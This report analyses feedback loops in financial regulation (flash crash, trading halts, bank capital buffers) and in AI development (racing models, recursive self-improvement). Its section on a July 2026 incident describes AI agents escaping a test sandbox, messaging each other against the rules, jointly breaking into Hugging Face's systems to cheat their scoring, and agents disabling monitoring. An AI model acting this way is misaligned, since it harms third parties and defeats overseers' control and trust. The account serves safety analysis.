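Finance has the longest record of rules designed to weaken amplifying loops. A trading halt pauses trading in a falling market to give buyers time to respond, and a capital buffer lets banks absorb losses without cutting their lending. Both have helped in some crises and failed in others, largely because of how regulators designed them.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

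On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The trouble began in the E-mini, a contract that follows the S&P 500 index of US shares and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The two US market regulators published their staffs' findings on 30 September 2010, according to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The times and prices in the table come from those findings, which the trade publication FOW summarised in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

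| New York time | Events | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| By 2:30 | Waiting orders to buy the E-mini have shrunk from $6 billion to $2.65 billion | Dow Jones index down about 2.5% on the day |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion | – |
| 2:41–2:44 | Fast traders, who had bought about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 | E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings | E-mini falls another 1.7% |
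| 2:45:28 | Waiting buy orders are down to $58 million, and CME pauses trading for five seconds | – |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes | E-mini steadies, then rises |
| 3:08 | – | E-mini nearly back to its earlier level |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Fast traders bought its contracts and soon resold them, which raised the volume, so the program sold more. If each contract it sold changed hands m times within a minute, the program would sell another 0.09·m contracts in the next minute. This multiplier, the gain of the loop, is 0.45 if contracts change hands five times and exceeds 1 if they change hands more than 11 times. The 9% limit restrains selling only if high volume means that buyers want to keep what they buy. The same fund had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, partly by hand, over five hours.

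Many people blamed fast traders. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini trade during market hours on that day and the three days before. It identified the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding little. As prices fell, the link between these accounts' trades and price changes stayed much the same as on the earlier days. Together, the accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so their usual behaviour left them able to absorb only a small volume of sales. Once the fast traders reached their limit, they sold as well, which coincided with further steep falls. Testing each account on a calm day would not have revealed the danger, because it came from the size of the sale relative to what all the accounts together would hold.

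CME's pause began automatically when a cascade of stop orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level) would have moved the price by more than 6 index points, or roughly half a per cent. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. Trading then restarted with an auction. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving buyers time to return.

The timing supports this. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the other 40,000 by 2:51, more than twice as fast, while prices were rising. So the recovery came from returning buyers, not from an end to the selling. But this was a single event, and buyers might have returned without the pause, since no bad news justified such low prices. The market also remained fragile. FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee* notes that the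 gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal but far fewer orders were waiting than before. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds could be too short after major news.

The pause covered only the E-mini, and a second crisis began in individual shares at about 2:45. Many firms' trading systems had shut down automatically in response to the extreme price moves. Each shutdown was a sensible precaution, but together they removed the buyers. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The market-wide halts then in force never triggered, so regulators added a rule that halted trading in a single share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

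### Market-wide halts in China and the United States

The United States introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and used them only once before 2020. China introduced its own on 1 January 2016, after its main share index fell 45% between June and August 2015. The Chinese index reached both thresholds for a halt on the first trading day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when the whole session lasted about half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule the next day.

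| | US, October 1997 | China, January 2016 | US, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall that triggers the first halt | 4.5% | 5% | 7% |
| Length of the first halt | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Fall that triggers the second halt | About 7.1% | 7% | 13% |
| Days with a first halt | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Days with a second halt | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Time from reopening to second halt | 24 minutes | Under 7 minutes; about 1 minute | – |

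In 1997 and in China, the second threshold for halting trading was less than three percentage points below the first, and the market reached it every time. In 2020 the gap was six points, and the market never reached the second threshold, although the S&P 500 closed 12% down on 16 March. On 18 March it closed 5.2% down, a smaller loss than when trading had stopped.

A narrow gap between the first and second thresholds makes a second halt likely even if nobody panics. Suppose that after trading reopens, prices move at random until the end of the day and traders ignore the second threshold. The next table gives the chance of reaching it for different standard deviations of the price change over the rest of the day.

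| Standard deviation | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 32% | 0.3% |
| 4 points | 62% | 13% |

A second halt therefore doesn't prove that the first one caused a panic. The events of 7 January are harder to explain by chance, because the index fell the last two points within about a minute of reopening.

### Why a halt can attract prices

The magnet effect is the tendency of prices to move faster towards a threshold as they approach it. The usual explanation comes from a 1994 model by Subrahmanyam, in which traders who need to sell do so early because they fear a halt will stop them later. This creates an amplifying loop, because their selling brings the halt closer and gives others a reason to hurry.

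*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows that the effect can arise even in a market with no other flaws. In its model, optimistic investors borrow to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. If bad news arrived while the market was closed, they could not sell and might be unable to repay. They therefore pay off all their loans when the market closes, and the price falls until it reflects only the pessimists' view.

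Suppose optimists value a share at $110, pessimists value it at $90, and the price is an average weighted by wealth. If pessimists own half the wealth, the price is $100, and a halt lowers it by $10 to $90. If pessimists own only a tenth, the price is $108, and a halt lowers it by $18. A market with few pessimists can therefore fall more sharply when investors expect a halt. They foresee the drop and start selling before the market reaches the threshold.

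The model also explains why regulators may set too tight a threshold. If they estimate how often halts would occur from data gathered before the rule existed, they miss the selling that the rule itself will provoke. In the model, halts make very large price ranges within a day less likely, but they tend to increase volatility before they take effect.

*Circuit breakers and market runs* presents a different model, which supports halts under some conditions. In this model, some investors sell early only because they fear that others will need to sell later, and closing the market prevents this wasteful rush. But closure harms investors who are selling because they already need cash, and an authority may not be able to tell which kind of selling is happening.

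### Evidence on the magnet effect

The US evidence comes mostly from days without a halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the data support its model. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey) describes the test, which used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose increasingly fast, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. The rise in volatility alone is weak evidence, because volatility usually rises in falling markets, but its acceleration near the threshold is stronger evidence.

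The best test compares similar falls with and without the rule. Jian, Zhu and colleagues did this in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, using second-by-second data on Chinese index futures. Under the rule, sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared a halt threshold. They found no such link in a period without the rule, even though the index then made a move that would have triggered a halt. As Subrahmanyam's theory predicts, orders from traders in a hurry increased near the threshold, while the supply of waiting orders did not change significantly.

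Jian and colleagues found no change in ordinary volatility or in the probability that prices would fall, so the magnet effect appeared only in the jumps. The rule lasted only four trading days. They report no major economic news in that period, but the central bank had set a weaker exchange rate on the morning of 7 January, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Both could have added to the selling.

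Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, also found a magnet effect in China, and found that it interacted with the country's limits on how far each share's price can move in a day. For a small group of shares that reached their upper limit during the collapse, one measure of the pull towards that limit was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt. These limits can also attract traders who hope to profit from them. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes large investors who push a share up to its limit and sell it the next day.

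By contrast, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, studied nine market-wide halts in six countries in March 2020 and reported less trading and greater stability around most of them. Several earlier studies of limits and halts found no magnet effect.

Together, the studies make it likely that a nearby threshold can change how people trade, but not that it always does. They support setting thresholds well outside a market's normal range, as Chen recommends in Vereckey's article. Chen also advises against relying on price alone, because a large fall can be a correct response to bad news. In March 2020 Chen saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as US prices approached the threshold, so the market might have managed without the halts. The wider gap in the United States avoided a second halt, but nobody can show that the first halt helped.

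### Halts in linked markets

In *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (2014), Brugler and Linton found that halting trading in a share might not improve trading in that share, but in falling markets it helped prevent poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares. In terms of feedback loops, the halt weakened the coupling between shares.

A halt that leaves a close substitute open can push trading into that substitute. In March 2020 E-mini prices hit their overnight limits several times. According to Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers*, total trading then fell, and a much larger share of it moved to SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Traders who could not use SPY had no good way to reduce their risk. Optiver is a trading firm and benefits from open markets, but the same weakness had appeared in the flash crash, when one market paused and the others kept running.

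### When capital rules deepen a downturn

Bank capital is the funding that comes from a bank's owners and absorbs its losses. Under Basel II, an international agreement of 2004, large banks could calculate how much capital they needed from their own estimates of the risk that borrowers would default. Riskier loans need more protection, so this makes sense for each bank, but in a recession all borrowers look riskier at once.

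Suppose a bank has lent $100 and has $8 of capital, and it must hold capital equal to 8% of its loans. If it loses $1, the remaining $7 can support $87.50 of loans at the 8% requirement. If the bank's risk estimates raise the requirement to 9%, the same $7 can support only about $78. When many banks cut lending, more borrowers fail, which causes further losses and raises the risk estimates again.

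*Procyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel, 2016) measured one part of this loop. German banks had moved only some of their loans to the new method when the 2008 financial crisis struck. Capital requirements on those loans rose by about half a percentage point, and banks cut them by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than loans with fixed requirements. This is good evidence that risk estimates affect lending, but it does not measure the gain of the whole loop, which also depends on how many borrowers fail because they cannot get credit.

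### Spain's dynamic provisioning

Spain built a stabilising loop into its banking rules in 2000. Banks everywhere make provisions, meaning that they set aside part of their profits to cover losses on loans. They normally do so once particular loans have gone bad, so provisions are low in a boom and high in a recession. Spain also required banks to build up a general fund in good years. From 2005, the amount a bank paid into the fund was roughly

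α·ΔC + β·C − S

Here C is the bank's lending, ΔC is the growth in lending, and S is the bank's provisions for loans already in trouble. α is the average loss expected on new loans, and β is the average level of S over a full economic cycle. If the result was negative, the bank drew on the fund.

The next table uses round numbers, with α at 2%, β at 0.6% and lending of €100.

| | Boom | Recession |
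|---|---|---|
| Growth in lending (ΔC) | €15 | −€5 |
| Provisions for troubled loans (S) | €0.20 | €1.50 |
| Paid into the fund | €0.70 | −€1.00 |
| Total charge to profits | €0.90 | €0.50 |

Without the fund, the charge would have risen from €0.20 to €1.50 as the economy turned down. The formula also used each bank's own lending and losses, so no authority first had to recognise a boom from a signal such as the credit-to-GDP gap.

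Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017), in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply*, tested the scheme by using records of individual loans to compare lending by banks that the rules had affected to different degrees. In the crisis, an extra percentage point of buffer raised the credit available to firms by 9 percentage points, employment at those firms by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point.

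The scheme did less to restrain the boom. Banks that had to set aside more lent less, but firms could borrow instead from banks that the rules affected less or did not cover. In the crisis, other banks were less able to step in, so the buffers mattered more. Rules that limit lending by one group of lenders are therefore weak when borrowers can easily switch to others, much as a halt in futures trading is weak when a similar fund keeps trading.

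The fund was also too small for the crisis. The rules capped it at 125% of α·C, or €2.50 in the example, enough to last two and a half years at the recession rate. Spain's banking crisis lasted longer, and Spain borrowed about €41 billion from its euro area partners to support its banks. The estimates show that the buffers preserved some lending, but not that they could have kept the whole banking system sound.

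### The release of buffers in 2020

After the financial crisis, the Basel III agreement introduced a countercyclical capital buffer. National authorities normally set it at up to 2.5% of banks' risk-weighted assets and release it in a downturn by lowering the requirement. The pandemic was its first major test.

Authorities could release only the capital buffers that banks had already built up. The Bank of England cut the UK countercyclical capital buffer rate from 1% to zero on 11 March 2020. The US rate was already zero, so US regulators had no such buffer to release. In the euro area, where few countries had built up large buffers, the European Central Bank estimated that national authorities had freed a little over €20 billion of capital by mid-April.

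Banks also have other buffers, which they may use without waiting for regulators to release them. But a bank whose capital falls into the buffer range faces limits on dividends and bonuses, and investors may see this as a sign of weakness. Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues (2022), in *Caution: Do Not Cross!*, found that euro area banks close to the top of the range lent less than banks with more room, even after allowing for other support measures. Firms that could not switch banks cut jobs. A buffer that banks are reluctant to use works like a higher minimum requirement and can amplify a downturn in the same way.

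A release avoids this problem by lowering the requirement, but banks must believe that the change will last. If they expect to rebuild the buffer within months, they have little reason to lend more now. The Bank of England therefore said that no increase would take effect before March 2022. The pandemic was a poor test of whether banks would use a released buffer to absorb heavy losses, because governments prevented those losses by guaranteeing many loans and supporting borrowers' incomes.

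### What finance had that other fields lack

An exchange can halt trading at a set threshold because it sees every price as it forms. Existing halts also apply to AI trading because it produces the same prices. But lost skills and the spread of false claims have no agreed unit of measurement. An institution could set thresholds for proxies, such as how often staff overrule the AI, but if it collected those figures monthly, a halt would come long after a fast failure.

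Capital works as a buffer because money can cover almost any financial loss. Other reserves are less flexible. A hospital with enough staff to work without AI is protected against an outage, but those staff cannot restore records that a faulty system has corrupted. The hospital would need a separate reserve for each kind of failure, and it could not rebuild lost skills as quickly as a bank can raise new capital.

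Finance also has authorities with the legal power to act on all market participants at once. All E-mini trades pass through one exchange, and exchanges were able to cancel the worst share trades of 6 May 2010. AI agents at different firms act through many separate systems, often in several countries, and some of their actions cannot be undone. Stopping can also do more harm than it does in a market. An investor who waits 15 minutes still owns the same shares, but a patient whose hospital suspends its AI triage system still needs treatment. The hospital therefore needs another way to provide that treatment before it can safely suspend the system.

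## Racing, incidents and correction among AI developers

The AI industry has no equivalent of a trading halt that would stop all developers at a set threshold. Whether risky practices spread or shrink therefore depends largely on how developers respond to rivals and to accidents. Competition can push them all to cut safeguards, and AI that helps to build better AI can speed up progress until safeguards fall behind. Accidents can prompt stronger safeguards if people learn of them and act in time.

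### Racing to be first

A developer that spends three months testing a model gives its rivals three months to catch up. If one developer skips the tests, the others have more reason to skip theirs. This is strategic complementarity, as in a bank run. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this loop.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

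Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, which is worth s·e·x/μ to it. But it also adds a risk of x in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ/(e·n)

or at s = 1 if this is larger than 1. More teams or more enmity lower safety. A larger μ raises it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The table gives the probability of disaster that follows from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

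| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Information about capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. The last row shows an exception. When enmity is low and skill matters little, the race is safer if all teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

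This result concerns teams' capabilities rather than their safety, so it doesn't count against reporting accidents. It does bear on a proposal OpenAI made on 30 November 2026. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants developers to prove their safeguards at agreed capability thresholds, and has decided to publish one of its measures of progress to help define those thresholds. In the model, publishing capabilities without a binding limit would usually raise the risk.

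The model describes a single race with one winner and no second chance. Real developers release one AI system after another, and can lose customers or face lawsuits when a system does harm. The model therefore can't show how accidents might restrain a race.

### Evidence of competitive pressure

The clearest written sign of this pressure is a clause that OpenAI added to its safety framework in April 2025. It allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first confirms that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause makes one company's weaker safeguards a reason for another to weaken its own, which is the link a race needs. But it only permits such a change, and does not show that OpenAI has ever lowered a safeguard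 because of a rival.

OpenAI still describes the competitive pressure as real. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the post that set out the November proposal, its leaders also credit competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. They argue that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and that OpenAI's 2026 pause set the company back competitively.

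OpenAI's pause in training is the best evidence against a simple race to the bottom. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. A company that always put speed first would not have accepted these delays or used that much computing power for monitoring.

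However, OpenAI was under outside pressure. In June the US government had asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The pause also followed a serious accident. It shows that competition did not outweigh everything else at one company, but it does not show what OpenAI would have done without outside scrutiny. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in rules that would slow its rivals too.

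### AI that improves AI

If better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research produces better AI, the two effects form an amplifying loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this loop must be for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps accelerating without more staff or computing power.

Let C be AI capability and A be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given capability. Let Ȧ be the rate at which A improves. An elasticity, ε(Y, X), is the percentage change in Y that follows from a 1% rise in X. Progress in A accelerates by itself if

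ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C)·ε(C, A) > 1

The first term measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The product measures the strength of the loop through AI, in which greater efficiency makes AI more capable and so speeds up discovery. As with loop gain, the strengths of the links within a loop multiply and the strengths of separate loops add, but the threshold of 1 has a different meaning. When the total is below 1, progress continues but its growth rate falls. At 1 the growth rate is constant, and above 1 it rises.

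To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as a product of three factors that must exceed 1.

| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research effort | 1 | Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year |
| Extra research effort per point of capability | About 0.09 | Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain while its models gained 16 points |
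| Response of capability to efficiency | 6.5 | How scores rise with computing power |

Capability here means the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. For the product to exceed 1, the middle factor would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. The estimate is ln(4)/16, or about 9%, so the product is 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think even this estimate is too high, because staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

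Other plausible inputs could change the result. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the effect has probably been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, the current figure would be 15%, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. With research effort still tripling, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. The feedback might instead be weaker if AI-assisted research ran short of computing power for experiments, or if AI improved mainly at tasks whose results are easy to check.

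Statements from Google DeepMind illustrate the difference between a loop that contributes to progress and one that accelerates it. In October 2026 the company said its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

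Both statements can be true. With a product of 0.56, AI would add a good deal to research, but progress would not accelerate without more staff or computing power. The loop may also have strengthened between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term more loosely. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that would help settle such questions, including how much developers spend on running AI for their own research. They have found almost no public data on this spending.

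### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented accident so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. AI agents in the test escaped that environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

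| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5–7 July | After another alert, OpenAI shuts down a compromised internal service, adds restrictions and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
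| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and starts containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model behind most of the attack |

OpenAI noticed the July activity 11 days after agents reached the internet and six days after the attack ended. Containment began 23 days after the June alert and about 55 days after an OpenAI team first saw agents break the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

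Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it, though OpenAI could redact confidential information. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

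The agents were drawn in by an amplifying loop, in which taking part became more useful as more agents shared their results. More than 50 joined the exchange within a few hours of its first message, and once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active quickly joined it. In their recorded reasoning, they recognised the attack as unethical but expected it to help the group. This is the kind of contagion by persuasion that Nagaraj and Lee model, observed in a real fleet of agents.

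Hugging Face's defence may be only part of the reason the attack ended. Tom's Hardware reports that the company stopped the attack two days after detecting it. But Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had already dropped sharply by the morning of 12 July, because many agents had finished their runs and the attack had produced little that helped them cheat.

The slow response may also have let training reinforce cheating. When an agent cheats successfully in training, it earns a reward, and training then makes cheating more likely. OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs that preceded the attack. It also reports that agents involved in July had trained during the weeks when unauthorised messages and internet access were possible. An earlier halt might have prevented some of this learning as well as the attack itself.

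### What the accident caused

Several restrictions followed, but some would probably have come anyway. The table counts days from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

| Response | Days | Evidence that the break-in caused it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces slower training | 28 | Strong: OpenAI names the break-in as one of two causes |
| OpenAI and the outside investigators publish reports | 36 | Strong: the break-in is their subject |
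| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | 69 | Indirect: the model fell short of its safety standards |
| California sues OpenAI | 118 | Strong: the state began investigating after the attack |
| OpenAI sets out new safeguards | 120 | Fairly strong: it had promised similar controls in its report on the break-in |

A second cause of the slowdown was Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, but said the model had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September and required stronger safeguards. Astra's abilities alone might have slowed the company. TechSpot notes that little more than a week before the announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had warned AI companies that the Senate would act if they did not slow down, but OpenAI did not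 name this threat as a reason.

It is harder to judge whether the break-in contributed to the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had announced in August that it now required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, partly because of the break-in, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the model would have met the earlier standards.

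California's lawsuit against OpenAI has the clearest origin. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the company after the Hugging Face hack, which he now calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

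### What the correcting loop needs

These events form a stabilising loop. Unsafe behaviour leads to accidents (plus), accidents lead to restrictions (plus), and restrictions reduce unsafe behaviour (minus). The loop works only if every link does, so harm alone may not be enough to reduce unsafe behaviour.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, rare, harmful events that officials and the public learn about at the same time. He found that they influence policy more when organised groups are ready to press for change. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, the US Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act, even though it had debated similar bills for years. California moved faster against OpenAI partly because it relied on existing laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

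The loop starts with disclosure. Hugging Face published its account within three days of the attack's end. OpenAI took longer to publish its own. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI had promised a report but given no date. The report appeared a month later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, corrections based on public reports would have responded to about a third of the incidents.

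Outside investigators also need enough access to find causes. According to The Decoder, METR argues that they should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The August investigation was narrower and did not cover the earlier incidents or OpenAI's response. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company.

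Disclosing an incident is of limited use unless someone finds out whose system did the harm. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face identified the attacker as an autonomous AI system but could not name its operator. OpenAI did so five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies established the connection by comparing their evidence. If criminals had run the agents on a freely downloadable model, nobody would have come forward, and the feedback loop might have stopped there.

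Someone must also have the power and the duty to act. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had found the cause of the alert, but the test continued because of a decision not to stop it. Under the rules announced in August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring finding something concerning. If the alert concerns a critical security limit and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff are therefore expected to justify continuing rather than stopping, and this change matters more than the faster alert.

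OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for halting work faster. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), research systems must stop producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and work halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. If they work as written, the safeguards cut the delay from alert to halt from 23 days to about half an hour. But the loop still depends on reliable monitoring, and Boone reports Bonta as saying that OpenAI had found in the autumn that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

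Public authorities act more slowly, and the penalties they can seek may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for a leading AI developer. The state is also asking for court orders and the surrender of profits, which could have far more effect.

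Finally, the harm has to be small enough that the companies involved can learn from it. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. Both companies could keep operating, preserve the evidence and change their systems.

### If the first failure cannot be undone

A serious objection is that this loop needs an accident to start it, and the first accident might be irreversible. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the break-in was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one.

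Simple arithmetic shows when the objection is strong. If each incident independently has a chance q of being irreversible, the chance that the first n incidents are all recoverable is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Incidents before safeguards improve | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 95% | 59% |
| 80 | 92% | 45% | 0.02% |

If developers improve their safeguards after a single incident, they will probably get the chance to learn even when q, the risk per incident, is 10%. If they wait until 80 incidents have occurred, their chance of learning falls below 50% even when q is 1%. These values of q are invented, and q would probably rise as models become more capable. The best protection is therefore to act on minor incidents.

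The Hugging Face case offers some support for this approach. The attack was the first part of the episode to do serious harm outside OpenAI, but the company had earlier warnings. It had seen agents break its rules in May and had traced an alert to the hacking test in June. Acting on either warning could have prevented the attack.

Some failures give no such signs, and Nagaraj and Lee's argument about irreversible acts applies to those. A developer can also respond to a model's abilities before the model does harm, as OpenAI did with Astra. This makes the loop faster because the developer responds to a test result rather than waiting for an accident. But tests carry their own risks, since the break-in began during a test meant to measure dangerous abilities. They also have to be secure enough to contain a failure.

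A developer is also most exposed to the pressure of a race when it acts before any harm has occurred, because it is sure to lose ground in order to prevent an accident that rivals may not expect. OpenAI has promised to work with other developers on common standards and to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. If those standards bound every leading developer, a company that halted a risky test would lose less ground.

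## Supervisory designs and the loops they act on

OpenAI's call for common standards is one of many proposals for influencing feedback loops that no single firm controls. No AI-driven financial crisis has yet tested these proposals, so the case for each rests on a model, experience in finance or the wording of a law.

| Design | What it changes in the loop | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| AI links between supervisors and firms | Observability and delay | A slower exercise by the Bank of England |
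| Automatic liquidity facilities | Strength and delay of a stabilising loop | The model of runs |
| Rules for critical suppliers | Coupling through shared faults | Existing rules on outsourcing |
| Higher capital and liquidity requirements | Strength of an amplifying loop | The record of bank buffers |
| Buffers for AI developers | Strength and delay of a stabilising loop | Analogy with bank rules |
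| EU law on systemic risk | Observability of one model or platform | Duties already in force |

### Supervision at machine speed

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024), which also contains the model of runs, proposes that financial authorities build their own AI systems. Supervisors now learn about banks mostly from lengthy reports, database extracts and conversations with staff. Under the proposal, an authority's AI would query the banks' AI systems directly, for example about what they would sell if a certain bond fell by 5%. It would add up the answers, send the combined effect back to the banks' systems, and query them again. Firms would also have to register every AI system they use in critical functions.

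The Bank of England ran a similar exercise by hand in 2024, with two rounds of answers. More rounds would help because each one reveals another pass through the loop. If the first fall in price is 1 and the loop gain is g, two rounds reveal a fall of 1 + g + g². That is 88% of the eventual fall if g is 0.5, but only 27% if g is 0.9. With a gain of 0.9, it would take 20 rounds to reveal 89%. A supervisor could extrapolate from two rounds if the gain were constant, but the gain may rise as losses grow.

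The main objection is that a system's answers don't commit it to trading the same way. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves expect AI systems to learn to anticipate regulators, and a system that recognises a hypothetical question might give an answer that doesn't match how it would trade. Supervisors could compare a system's answers with its later trades, but this check works best on ordinary days, and Danielsson and Uthemann stress that every crisis differs from the last. The links are therefore more promising for measuring how alike firms' systems are, which no survey measures, than for forecasting a crisis.

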